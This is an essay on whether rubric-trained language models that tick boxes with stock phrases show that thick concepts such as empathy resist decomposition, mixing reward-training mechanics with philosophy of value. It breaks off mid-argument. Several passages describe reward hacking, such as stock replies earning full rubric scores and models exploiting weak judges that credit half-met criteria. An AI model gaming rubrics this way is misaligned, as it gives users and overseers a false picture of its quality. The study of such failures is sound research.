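# Does formulaic compliance show that thick value concepts resist decomposition?

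## Value words turned into scored checklists, and three readings of box-ticking

Thick concepts, such as cruel, fair, tactful and empathetic, both evaluate and describe. Calling an act cruel condemns it and also tells the listener something fairly specific about it. Developers of language models want their models to have qualities such as tact and empathy, but training requires a score. A common solution is decomposition, which means replacing the value word with a list of criteria that can be checked separately. A second language model checks each answer against the list, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. A model can learn to pass every check by using stock phrases, without having the quality itself.

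Some people conclude from that outcome that nobody can itemize a quality like empathy. Others think the list was bad, and still others think any score becomes unreliable once a training process optimizes for it hard enough. These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

### Thick concepts, thin concepts and thin criteria

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Thin concepts, such as good, bad or wrong, evaluate with little descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts bad with selfish. Calling an act selfish evaluates it, as calling it bad does, but also claims that the agent gave herself some degree of priority over others. An act without that feature isn't selfish, however bad it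 is. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary between thick and thin (a moral realist will say that the world also settles what is wrong), but the examples are clear enough to work with.

A thin criterion is a factual or format check that needs little evaluative judgement, such as "under 200 words". In practice, this is nearly the opposite of a criterion that uses a thin concept, such as "the response is good", which leaves the judge to do all the evaluating.

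*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) draws a related distinction between verifiable and fuzzy criteria. A program can check a verifiable criterion by extracting the relevant content and matching it against a known target, such as an option letter. Fuzzy criteria need language understanding, but not all of them are thick. Deciding whether a reply mentions a grief counsellor requires understanding English but hardly any judgement about value.

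### From "be empathetic" to a list

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, describes their default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. One of the Spec's principles is "Be empathetic".

There is some evidence that the public endorses the Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a set of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. But the participants did not have to read the Spec, which OpenAI calls inherently underspecified. They endorsed certain replies, and the connection between those replies and the Spec's text depends on the model's interpretation of the principles.

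Neither the principle nor the endorsement gives a training algorithm a number for each new reply. A developer could get one from a holistic reward, which is an overall score or preference for a response, made without a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual case against using only holistic rewards, which is that reward models trained on human preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. A rubric (a list of weighted criteria in ordinary language) also has the advantage that people can read it and argue about it.

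In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) worked with participants from OpenAI's survey to turn principles into criteria. "Be empathetic" was among the principles that seeded the prompts. Participants rated ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. For each prompt, the team also distilled a core set of up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict.

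In one of these prompts, which the team links to "Be empathetic", a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The four core criteria require the reply to encourage the parent to express unconditional love, keep a neutral and non-judgmental tone, affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and include at least three conversation starters with a short script. Checking the last criterion is mostly a matter of counting. The second and third are in tension, although an earlier step was supposed to keep only compatible criteria. GPT-5-Thinking met all four, partly with the line "I love you no matter what". GPT-5-Chat met two, including the one on equal legitimacy, though it is hard to find a sentence in its reply that justifies that credit.

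Scores like these predict people's preferences better than chance. In a follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with the crowd's averaged ranking was about 75%. But the study optimized for the score only by rewriting a reply that people already liked, up to three times. The team warns that treating the score as an optimization target may produce "checklist-style responses that satisfy items superficially".

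### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning does treat the score as a target. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues tested on medical and scientific questions, a strong model first writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The model in training, called the policy, then produces 16 different responses to the prompt. A judge, which is another language model, reads the responses and assesses them against the rubric. In the simplest arrangement it returns a yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the normalized weighted sum of those verdicts:

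$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive, which makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

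Some rubrics instead give undesirable properties a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by adding the weights of the desired properties it has to the absolute weights of the undesirable properties it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all absolute weights.

Aggregation is the rule that turns verdicts on single criteria into one score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes the linear sum as the default. Gunjal and colleagues' main alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and have it give a single mark from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better than the explicit sum.

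The last step is the policy update. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If $A_i$ is positive, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like that one more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. The update uses only how each response scored relative to the other responses to the same prompt, with no reference to empathy or medical soundness.

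The method works well enough that people use it. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% over training on a judge's direct overall marks on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so part of that gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. Their gain on a multiple-choice science test, which isn't scored by rubric, is smaller, at up to 7%. Applying one fixed list of generic criteria to every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific rubrics.

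### A reply to a bereaved user

Suppose a user writes that her father died on Tuesday, that she has to give the eulogy on Friday, and that she had not spoken to him for two years, while everyone keeps telling her what a wonderful man he was. A developer scores replies with a five-item empathy rubric on the weights above. (The case is an invention, to show the arithmetic.)

One reply reads: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Losing a parent is one of the hardest things a person can go through. Whatever you are feeling right now, whether it is sadness, anger or numbness, is completely valid, and there is no right way to grieve. Please be gentle with yourself. A grief counsellor or support group can help if things become overwhelming, and I'm here whenever you want to talk."

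A shorter one reads: "I'm sorry about your father. It's hard to give that speech to people who miss him when you had stopped speaking to him. You don't have to describe the man they knew. One true memory is enough, even an old one. Does one come to mind?"

| Criterion | Weight | Stock reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's loss | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Names a feeling and treats it as legitimate | 1.0 | yes | no |
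| Does not judge the user or play down the loss | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Invites the user to say more | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Mentions counselling or a support group | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Reward | 3.9 in all | 3.9/3.9 = 1.00 | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 |

Most readers will prefer the shorter reply. It addresses the eulogy, the estrangement and the awkwardness of the praise, which is what the user was writing about. The stock reply mentions none of this. You could send it unchanged to someone who nursed her mother through a long illness and now feels mostly relief.

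If a GRPO group contains both replies, plus one that skips only the counselling (0.92) and one that skips only the naming of a feeling (0.74), the group's average is 0.83 and its standard deviation 0.13. The stock reply then gets an advantage of about +1.2 and the shorter reply about −1.2, so the update pushes the policy towards the worse reply and away from the better one. Since the stock reply would score full marks for nearly any bereaved user, the same thing happens with every prompt of this kind.

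The counselling item resembles a rule that Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* discusses, "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". The concern is that a model that learns to follow this rule even when it does not serve the person may generalize to caring more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. As a contrast, the document gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. A good answer could point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time and that the grief reflects how much the person cared, without claiming that nothing could have helped. That reply suits this case, but it could become a stock phrase if a rubric awarded points for it.

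### What counts as formulaic compliance

Formulaic compliance means meeting the stated criteria with stock moves that vary little with the case, while lacking the quality the criteria stand for, as judged by some standard other than the rubric. Each of these three features needs its own evidence. A competent judge can establish that a response meets the criteria. To show that the moves vary little, a researcher has to give the model cases that call for different treatment and see whether the replies differ. To show that the quality is missing, the researcher needs human raters, a comparison by judges who never see the rubric, or held-out criteria (criteria used to evaluate a model but never to train it).

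Experiments rarely supply all of this at once. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on held-out criteria from physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This is good evidence of a missing quality, although a language model did the scoring in both cases, and weaker evidence of insensitivity to the case. A score of 32.1 out of 100 is also far from ticking every box. The perfect score in the bereavement example is therefore a limiting case, and actual training tends to produce partial compliance.

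Long-windedness does not explain formulaic compliance, though the two often occur together. The trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, and its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters but failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Yet cutting the answers by 42% did not change the held-out score. The stock reply to the bereaved user is already under 70 words, and trimming it to 30 would not make it more specific to her father.

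Reward hacking means raising the measured quantity while the desired quality stalls or falls. Formulaic compliance that results from training is one form of it. In another form, the response does not meet the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues document many cases where a criterion required two things and a weak judge gave credit to a response that contained only one. A model that exploits such a judge is exploiting a marking error, so its score does not show whether the criteria, properly checked, would have captured the quality. Formulaic compliance can also occur without any model training, as when call-centre staff read sympathy from a script.

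Other conventions serve people well. Both replies in the example open with some version of "I'm sorry", and the user is unlikely to mind that thousands of other people have heard the same words. Emergency operators ask every caller the same questions in the same order, and callers are better off for it. Treating cases the same way is a fault only when they call for different treatment, so even a careful finding that models' empathic replies follow a template does not show that the replies lack empathy.

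### Three readings

On the undecomposability reading, box-ticking occurs because the quality cannot be itemized, so neither five criteria nor fifty could capture it. On this view, the shorter reply was good because it responded to what mattered to this user, and no list drawn up in advance can name what will matter to the next one. The reading has a precedent in an argument by John McDowell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him as arguing that someone who cannot enter into an evaluative outlook could not learn to apply its terms correctly from a neutral description; a related thesis, shapelessness, is that the things a value word covers have no unity that can be stated in purely descriptive terms.

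Some working practice fits this reading. When Hitzig and colleagues cleaned their crowd's criteria, they removed those that were too subjective to operationalize, and someone who thinks empathy can't be decomposed will suspect that part of it was lost. The same filter also removed plain contradictions and entries such as "+1", so this isn't proof. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a document that explains the reasons behind them, which it hopes will lead to better judgement in new situations. But that is an argument about how training generalizes, and someone could accept it and still think that a long enough list would define empathy. Anthropic also concedes that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some for the highest-stakes cases.

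The faulty-rubric reading attributes the failure to defects in this rubric, its judge or its aggregation, all of which could be fixed. The list for the bereaved user had no item about the eulogy, so the eulogy earned nothing. Adding the criterion "helps with the eulogy the user has to give" narrows the gap between the shorter reply and the stock one. Even at the top weight of 1.0, the shorter reply still loses by 0.73 to 0.80, because the stock reply can make up the difference on easier items when the scores are summed. The order reverses only when the new criterion weighs more than 1.3, so fixing the rubric may require changing the weights or the aggregation as well as the list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues found damage from weak judges and further damage where the rubric omitted important failures.

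On the optimization reading, box-ticking occurs because any proxy, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for the quality wanted, drifts from its target when optimized enough. Mahmoud and colleagues describe rubric rewards as proxies in this sense. The reading is attractive because it assumes nothing special about empathy. It predicts the same drift for a rubric about tidy code and for a holistic reward with no checklist. The complaint about preference models and length suggests that holistic rewards do drift. The reading also predicts that the rubric will look best early in training and worse later.

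All three readings can be true together. The bereavement rubric lacked an item, the training optimized for whatever items there were, and perhaps no finite list would have covered every mourner. To estimate how much of the gap between the rubric score and an independent standard each reading explains, one can repair the rubric while holding the amount of training fixed, or train less while holding the rubric fixed, and see how much of the gap closes. Undecomposability can explain at most what remains after both changes, and it may explain less, since the repair may have been poor.

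Both sides of the argument can explain away any result. Those who believe in better rubrics can answer every failure by proposing another criterion, while those who believe that empathy resists itemizing can answer every success by saying that the list worked only because a word like "appropriately" or "sensitively" in one of its items left the judge to supply the empathy. Each side therefore has to commit in advance to what would count against it. Defenders of rubrics have to say how many repairs may fail before they stop blaming the particular rubric, and their opponents have to say which words a criterion may contain and still count as part of a decomposition.

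## What it means for a value concept to resist decomposition

Whether empathy resists decomposition depends on which words the list may contain. If any word is allowed, decomposition is trivial, because the one-item list "is empathetic" fits every case.

The philosophers who began this debate asked whether anyone could pick out the cruel, the fair or the tactful in wholly non-evaluative terms, like those used for shapes and word counts. Most written rubrics are not limited to such terms. In the bereavement example, applying the item "does not judge the user or play down the loss" takes some evaluation, though less than applying "is empathetic" does. So even if no non-evaluative list could capture empathy, a good rubric for it might still be possible.

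### Williams, McDowell and the outsider

Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from "thick description", a phrase that Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used for accounts of behaviour that include its purpose and cultural meaning. Williams's thick concepts involve evaluation, but thick description need not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes two features that Williams attributed to thick concepts. They are action-guiding because when one applies, that typically gives somebody a reason to act. They are world-guided because facts control their use. They have conditions for correct application, and competent users can largely agree on whether they apply in a new situation. Williams also thought that thick concepts allow for helpful advisers. A friend who tells you that keeping quiet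 would be cowardly may have noticed something you missed. But few people would accept that abortion is wrong merely because a qualified professor had concluded that it is.

For Williams, agreement about new cases is part of what makes a concept thick. A quality that nobody could reliably recognize from one case to the next would not be thick in his sense, so "thick" does not mean something like "ineffable".

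The disentangling argument, which philosophers usually credit to McDowell, is aimed at a particular account of how description and evaluation fit together. R. M. Hare held that a thick word has a descriptive part, which settles what the word applies to, and an evaluative part, which adds approval or disapproval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument against this account using the word "chaste":

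1. If the descriptive part alone settles what "chaste" applies to, then an outsider who has no grasp of the evaluation could still learn to apply the word correctly to new cases.
2. Such an outsider could not do this.
3. So the descriptive part alone does not settle what "chaste" applies to.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on the second premise. The outsider here doesn't take up the point of view of people who use the word "chastity", even in imagination, and has to work from the surface features of past cases. Williams allowed that an anthropologist could learn the word by imaginatively taking up that point of view, so merely thinking chastity is silly doesn't make someone an outsider in this sense.

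Suppose an outsider of this kind reads a thousand replies that people have called empathetic and notices that they tend to contain condolences, names of feelings and invitations to say more. She would probably approve of the stock reply to the bereaved daughter. The two sides disagree about whether reading a million replies would help the outsider.

Hare thought a speaker can strip the evaluation out of "chaste" by using scare quotes or a certain tone of voice, which leaves a purely descriptive concept with the same extension (the set of things a term applies to). With enough observation, he thought, an outsider could learn that concept by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers answer that the relevant resemblances are themselves evaluative, so the outsider would not see them. The argument about learning therefore depends on what the instances of an evaluative concept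 have in common.

### Shapelessness

Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell never gave the disentangling argument in its usual form. McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, including thin concepts, and his main contribution was to explain why the outsider would fail.

The explanation starts from supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value without also differing in some non-evaluative way. If one apology is tactful and another isn't, there must be a difference in the wording, the timing, the listener's history or something else of that sort. It is natural to infer that all tactful acts share some non-evaluative feature that other acts lack. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't follow:

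1. Supervenience guarantees some non-evaluative difference between any tactful act and any act that isn't tactful.
2. The difference may be a new one for each pair of acts, so these differences need not add up to a single feature that all tactful acts share.
3. So however many tactful acts we list, there may be no non-evaluative way of grouping just those acts together.
4. If there is none, an outsider has nothing to latch on to and cannot "go on to new cases".

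A concept is non-evaluatively shapeless if the third step describes it correctly. Roberts explains the "shape" of a concept as the real resemblance between the things that fall under it. A shapeless concept still has an evaluative shape. All tactful acts, for example, are alike in being tactful. But it lacks a resemblance that someone could state or detect without the evaluative concept. Inventing a new word for the missing feature would not help, since people might only be able to learn the new word through the old one.

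The argument's conclusion is only that there *may* be no such grouping. Roberts concedes that nobody has a conclusive argument for shapelessness, but adds that nobody has one against it either. Most of the support comes from examples. She points out that you can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying in it and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples of kindness, including shovelling a neighbour's snow, adopting a stray cat and standing up to a bully.

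These examples are suggestive, but it's very hard to show that no unifying description exists by listing cases that look dissimilar. Bats and whales look very different, yet both are mammals. The encyclopedia mentions one possible unifying description of the kind acts, that they all benefit others by treating them as ends in themselves, where benefit could just mean an increase in happiness. A defender of shapelessness can fairly object that "treating others as ends" is hardly non-evaluative.

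Roberts argues that if shapelessness is true, two acts could share all their own non-evaluative features and yet only one of them be tactful, because of something in the surroundings. To rule this out for certain, one would have to compare the non-evaluative features of the whole world. This is awkward for anyone who scores single replies, because a judge sees only the prompt and the response. If the bereaved woman's sister sent her the same consoling sentence an hour earlier, neither text will contain the fact that makes the sentence tactless.

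### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy's work supplies another route to the conclusion that lists must fail. Holism about reasons, as Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, defines it, is the thesis that a non-evaluative consideration that is a reason for an action in one context may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Applied to rubrics, the argument would run as follows:

1. A feature that makes one reply empathetic may make no difference to another reply, or may make it worse.
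2. A list of criteria gives each feature the same contribution every time.
3. So no list of criteria gives the right verdict in every case.

The first premise is plausible. Telling the truth or telling a white lie can be the kind thing to do, depending on the situation. Suggesting counselling will relieve one mourner and feel like a brush-off to another.

The second premise is true of a weighted sum with fixed weights but false of lists in general. The one-line rule "tell her the truth if she can still act on it, and otherwise spare her" treats honesty as a reason in one context and not in another. Holism is therefore a problem for criteria that a developer scores separately and adds up. The developer could respond by letting some criteria count only in combination.

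The argument from holism to the failure of every list needs a further premise, that nobody can codify how context changes a feature's contribution. Roberts makes this point in discussing attempts to analyse "tactful". If we could state in a manageable set of principles when a feature counts and when it doesn't, we could add those principles to the description. Particularism, which Dancy also defends, supplies the premise. In the form relevant here, it holds that there are no true and useful general principles about what an act must be like to be tactful. That claim is much stronger than holism, and examples of features whose significance changes with context don't establish it.

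### Pulling description and evaluation apart

Simon Blackburn accepts that an outsider would misapply evaluative words, but he denies that this reveals a special kind of concept in which fact and value are fused. He thinks there are only loaded words, and that the attitude they carry comes from how people use them and is not part of the concepts they express.

His example is the word "fat" said with a sneer. People who despise fatness might exempt the tenor Luciano Pavarotti because he was so impressive in other ways. The word describes Pavarotti accurately, but the sneer would be out of place. So someone who knew only who was fat could not predict who would be called "fat" with a sneer. The attitude partly determines where the sneering word applies, even though the attitude and the description are separate.

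Roberts adds that the reasons for exempting people must be impossible to codify. Otherwise, the description "fat, except in the following circumstances" would cover the same people, and the attitude would not be needed to pick them out. So separating description from attitude does not by itself produce a checklist. Someone who agrees with Blackburn about the concept of empathy may still need a person with the right attitudes to judge which replies are empathetic.

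Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a different reply. They argue that the meaning of a thick word specifies only the type of descriptive property that matters, and that we need evaluation to select the particular properties. On their analysis, calling a distribution just means roughly that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties, of the type that distributions have as distributions, which make any distribution that has them good. This explains how an egalitarian and a libertarian can share the concept of justice while disagreeing about which distributions are just. It also explains why the outsider fails, since she lacks the evaluations needed to select the right properties.

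The description of a virtue includes an evaluation. For example, a courageous act involves accepting a risk of harm to oneself for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, so nobody can tell which acts fit the description without deciding what counts as a good.

The analysis of "just" allows that there is a complete list of the descriptive properties that make distributions good. The list may be finite and even quite tidy, although nobody could find it by reflecting on the meaning of the word. The concept and the list would be related like the concepts of water and H₂O, which apply to the same stuff although neither contains the other. So someone who tries for years to define fairness in descriptive terms and fails has not shown that no such list exists.

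People who write rubrics can divide the work in a similar way. With the criterion "addresses what is hardest about this user's situation", the writer specifies in advance what type of thing to look for, and the judge identifies it. The shorter reply to the bereaved woman meets this criterion and the stock reply does not. Whether this counts as decomposing empathy depends partly on how decomposition is defined, because deciding what is "hardest" is itself an evaluation. But it is a narrower evaluation than deciding whether a reply is empathetic, and a second judge can check it.

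A thick concept can also be shapeless and still have an analysis. Roberts constructs an analysis of "tactful" on which a tactful act has features of a certain non-evaluative sort and is good because of them, though nothing non-evaluative unites those features across cases. This still breaks the concept into a description and a thin evaluation. She argues that to reject such an analysis, one must also hold that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good. That last dispute makes little difference to rubrics, because a judge who finds a reply tactful will score it the same way whichever theory is correct.

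### Whether a learnable concept needs a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in the opposite direction, from the fact that people learn evaluative words to the existence of a pattern. Roberts cites their "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) as part of a debate about the "pattern problem", which has mostly concerned thin words such as "right". The argument carries over to thick ones:

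1. People learn an evaluative word from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new cases, and agree with one another often enough for the word to be useful.
3. They could do this only if the new cases had something in common with the old ones to which the learners were responding.
4. Cases cannot differ evaluatively without differing non-evaluatively.
5. So the things the word applies to share a non-evaluative pattern.

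A defender of shapelessness can accept the first four steps and reject the conclusion. On this view, the feature the cases share is evaluative, and children learn to see it because adults raise them to care about the right things. The fourth step just states supervenience, and McDowell had already argued that supervenience does not guarantee a shared non-evaluative feature.

Both sides are partly right. A person who correctly sorts replies she has never seen relies on what she reads and what she already knows and cares about. Her brain is finite, so some finite process leads from these to her judgments. It would be odd to deny that her sorting follows any pattern, and a machine could in principle learn it. But the process may pick out a long, irregular disjunction (this kind of remark to this kind of mourner, or that kind of remark to that kind) that nobody would think of as one thing unless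 they already had the concept of empathy. Roberts notes that a defender of shapelessness can strengthen the case with an account of properties on which such disjunctions don't count as properties.

Metaphysicians have reason to care which disjunctions are properties, but the question hardly matters for training a model. A system that classified new replies correctly would be just as useful if the replies it picked out had no real unity. The complexity of the pattern does matter. Väyrynen points out that a pattern too complex for language or thought to capture would not make the evaluative shapeless, since shapelessness is supposed to hold in principle. But such a pattern would not help someone write a rubric.

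### What shapelessness would establish

Väyrynen also gives the most careful formulation of the thesis, which is that no independently intelligible non-evaluative similarity unifies the things an evaluative term applies to, whether or not anybody thought such a similarity was part of the term's meaning. A similarity is independently intelligible if someone could understand it without already understanding the evaluative term.

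Several familiar views do not entail that evaluative concepts are shapeless. One can hold that no set of facts entails a value judgement and still think that all good things happen to share a descriptive feature. One can also agree with G. E. Moore that goodness is not a natural property, while allowing that all and only intrinsically good things increase utility. In that case goodness would have a non-evaluative shape without being identical to it. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless, and he replies that, for all we know, they aren't.

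His main objection is that even if evaluative concepts are shapeless, that may have nothing to do with value in particular. Perhaps the pains of all sentient animals have nothing in common except that they are pains, so nobody could say what they share without using the word "pain" or something close to it. Väyrynen notes that this would not rule out non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical ones without being reducible to them. If evaluative concepts are shapeless for the same general reasons, their shapelessness reveals little about evaluation.

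This objection is especially relevant to empathy, because "empathetic" is partly a psychological word. An empathetic person has to grasp how somebody else feels. A checklist for recognizing amusement or pain might fail in much the same way as one for empathy, and we wouldn't explain that failure by saying that values can't be itemized. To show that evaluation causes the failure, one would have to find that checklists work less well for evaluative qualities than for non-evaluative ones of similar complexity.

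### Four claims of different strength

People who say that a value resists decomposition may mean any of at least four things.

- **No definition.** No other words give the meaning of the value word.
- **No complete list.** No finite list of separately checkable criteria gives the right verdict in every case.
- **No robust list.** Every list stops tracking the quality once someone optimizes against it, however well it did before.
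- **No learnable pattern.** Nobody could learn from examples to recognize new instances.

| Claim | "Fair" | "Empathetic" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | Doubtful if the definition may use "good"; open if it may not | Doubtful, since "responsive to how another person feels" is at least a start |
| No complete list | Plausible for fairness in general | Plausible, given how much mourners differ |
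| No robust list | False for some narrow tasks | Plausible for lists of stock moves, open for others |
| No learnable pattern | False on ordinary evidence | False on ordinary evidence |

"Fair" is a slightly awkward test case, because Samuel Scheffler gave it as an example of a word that is hard to class as either thick or thin, and Williams came to agree that thickness is a matter of degree. The word is evaluative and has some descriptive content. Equal shares are often fair, but so is giving more to someone who needs more, or who worked longer, or to whom you promised it. Any short list of conditions seems to leave out a consideration that should decide some case. Yet people who have learned the word can classify new cases, and although they argue about whether taxes are fair, they usually agree that it is unfair for a referee to take a bribe.

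Empathy is similar. A reader who has never met an estranged daughter with a eulogy to write can still see that the shorter reply helps her more than the stock one. The reader didn't learn to see this from a list of all the situations in which a person may be bereaved.

None of the first three claims supports the fourth. Even if no checklist can capture a quality, a learner may still be able to acquire it.

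One way a value concept could resist decomposition is by lacking a definition in terms of simpler concepts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas point out that the only thing one can add to the concept "coloured" to get the concept "red" is redness itself. They think that thick concepts such as "brutal" are related to "bad" in the same way. If so, "brutal" can't be defined as "bad" plus something else. But children learn "red" from samples, without needing a definition.

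Whether the lack of a complete list entails that a quality can't be learned depends on what counts as a list. Brains are finite, and so are language models, which consist of a very large but finite collection of numbers. If those numbers counted as a list, no finite learner could master a quality that had no finite list. But nobody means this by a rubric, and the claim is interesting only if a list is something a person could write down and a judge could check item by item. In that sense the entailment fails, because people reliably recognize many things, such as a friend's handwriting, that have no such list.

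The fourth claim doesn't follow from a list's failure under optimization either. Suppose a school tests fluency in French with a published list of 500 words. Among pupils who learned French in the usual way, the score might be an excellent guide to fluency. Once pupils start memorizing the list, the score becomes a poor guide. Fluency is still learnable, and a French speaker can detect its absence within a minute.

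Even together, the three claims don't rule out a learnable pattern. You can recognize your friend's face even though you can't define it, you can't write a checklist that settles whether a face is your friend's, and a mask-maker who knew your checklist could make a face that passed it.

The difference between the second and third claims also matters. If a list fit every case and its judge never made a mistake, it would be robust to optimization, because a response could satisfy it only by having the quality. So if no list is robust, no list is complete. The reverse doesn't hold, because a list can be incomplete by being too strict. It may exclude some responses that have the quality while including none that lack it, and such a list is safe to optimize against.

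A developer who wants empathetic replies needs criteria that only empathetic replies can meet, but the criteria don't have to cover every possible empathetic reply. The old rule for sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses, comes close to meeting this standard for fairness. It doesn't define fairness and is useless for most questions about it, but a cutter who tries her hardest to get a large piece will cut the cake in half. Particularists will point out that an equal division isn't fair if one of the two is starving, so the rule works only within limits.

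McDowell and Dancy's position depends on insiders being able to learn evaluative concepts and apply them to new cases, since they think outsiders lack this ability. Their position therefore doesn't support the claim that there is no learnable pattern, but they would deny that the insider's ability comes from grasping a non-evaluative rule.

The view that box-ticking shows empathy can't be decomposed rests on the claim that no list of its criteria is complete. Even if that is true, a holistic judge, human or machine, might still recognize empathy and reward it. A stronger claim is that empathy has no learnable pattern, in which case a holistic judge would do no better than a checklist. A model gaming a rubric in training is most directly evidence about whether that rubric was robust. Concluding that no list could be complete requires further premises.

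### Measures set with the people concerned

Social scientists routinely measure things named by thick terms. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses two of them, intelligence and health. Calling someone intelligent both praises her and describes what she can do. Scholars disagree about which abilities count as intelligence partly because they disagree about which abilities are worth having.

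One common response, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take from Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, is to turn the thick concept into a technical term. Some intelligence researchers propose to study only Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that expresses how far people's results on different mental tasks vary together. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that this calculation does not replace the argument about values, because *g* covers only the most general of three levels that interest researchers. The other two are performance on families of tasks, such as those that use working memory, and on single tasks. Researchers who study these still have to settle where one ability ends and another begins, and the answer depends partly on what they want the test for. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, for example, designed the first intelligence test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with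 learning difficulties.

An empathy rubric can also define a technical term. "Scores 3.9 out of 3.9 on this list" is precise and may be true, but problems arise when a developer treats it as equivalent to "is empathetic".

Alexandrova and Fabian themselves think that thick concepts are measurable, provided that the people whose lives a measure describes help to set it. A measure of well-being contains judgements about what makes a life go well, and researchers have no special authority to make those judgements for everyone else. The measure has to be reasonable for its purpose, but it doesn't have to rest on an agreed definition or fit every possible case. For the bereavement rubric, this would mean asking bereaved people what a good reply does. They might say that a question about the person who died matters more to them than a list of feelings they are allowed to have, and the rubric's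 weights would then change. The participants who rated and added criteria for Hitzig and colleagues had a similar role, though the criteria covered many subjects and the participants were not chosen for having experienced the situations in question.

Participation helps address whose values the criteria express, but it does much less to protect the criteria from optimization. People who fill in a well-being survey usually gain nothing from a high score, whereas training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well. Even if bereaved people wrote the criterion "asks about the person who died", a model could meet it by asking the same question every time.

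### "Thick" in work on AI alignment

Some AI researchers have adopted the vocabulary of thick concepts, though not always in the philosophers' sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) stay fairly close to that sense in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a ranking of outcomes by preference fails to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. As one alternative, they suggest that AI systems learn evaluative concepts and use them as inputs to decisions. That proposal assumes the concepts are learnable, so it is compatible with the view that they have no complete checklist, but not with the view that they have no pattern.

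In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", meaning structured ways of representing values and norms. A thick model should distinguish values from addictions and passing fads, represent norms that people share, and carry over to new situations. The term alludes to both thick concepts and thick description, but here the thin alternatives are preference orderings, which contain no information about why someone prefers one thing to another, and plain text that doesn't specify what a value is. Edelman and colleagues put OpenAI's Model Spec in the plain-text group, even though its instruction "Be empathetic" uses a concept that Williams would have called thick. Conversely, an explicit breakdown of empathy into structured parts could qualify as a thick model of value, although McDowell's followers would expect such a breakdown to fail if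 its parts were wholly non-evaluative.

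## The argument from box-ticking to undecomposability, premise by premise

The stock reply to the bereaved daughter gets full marks, and it isn't empathetic. People who conclude from cases like this that nobody can itemize empathy are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The model met the criteria.
2. The response lacks the quality.
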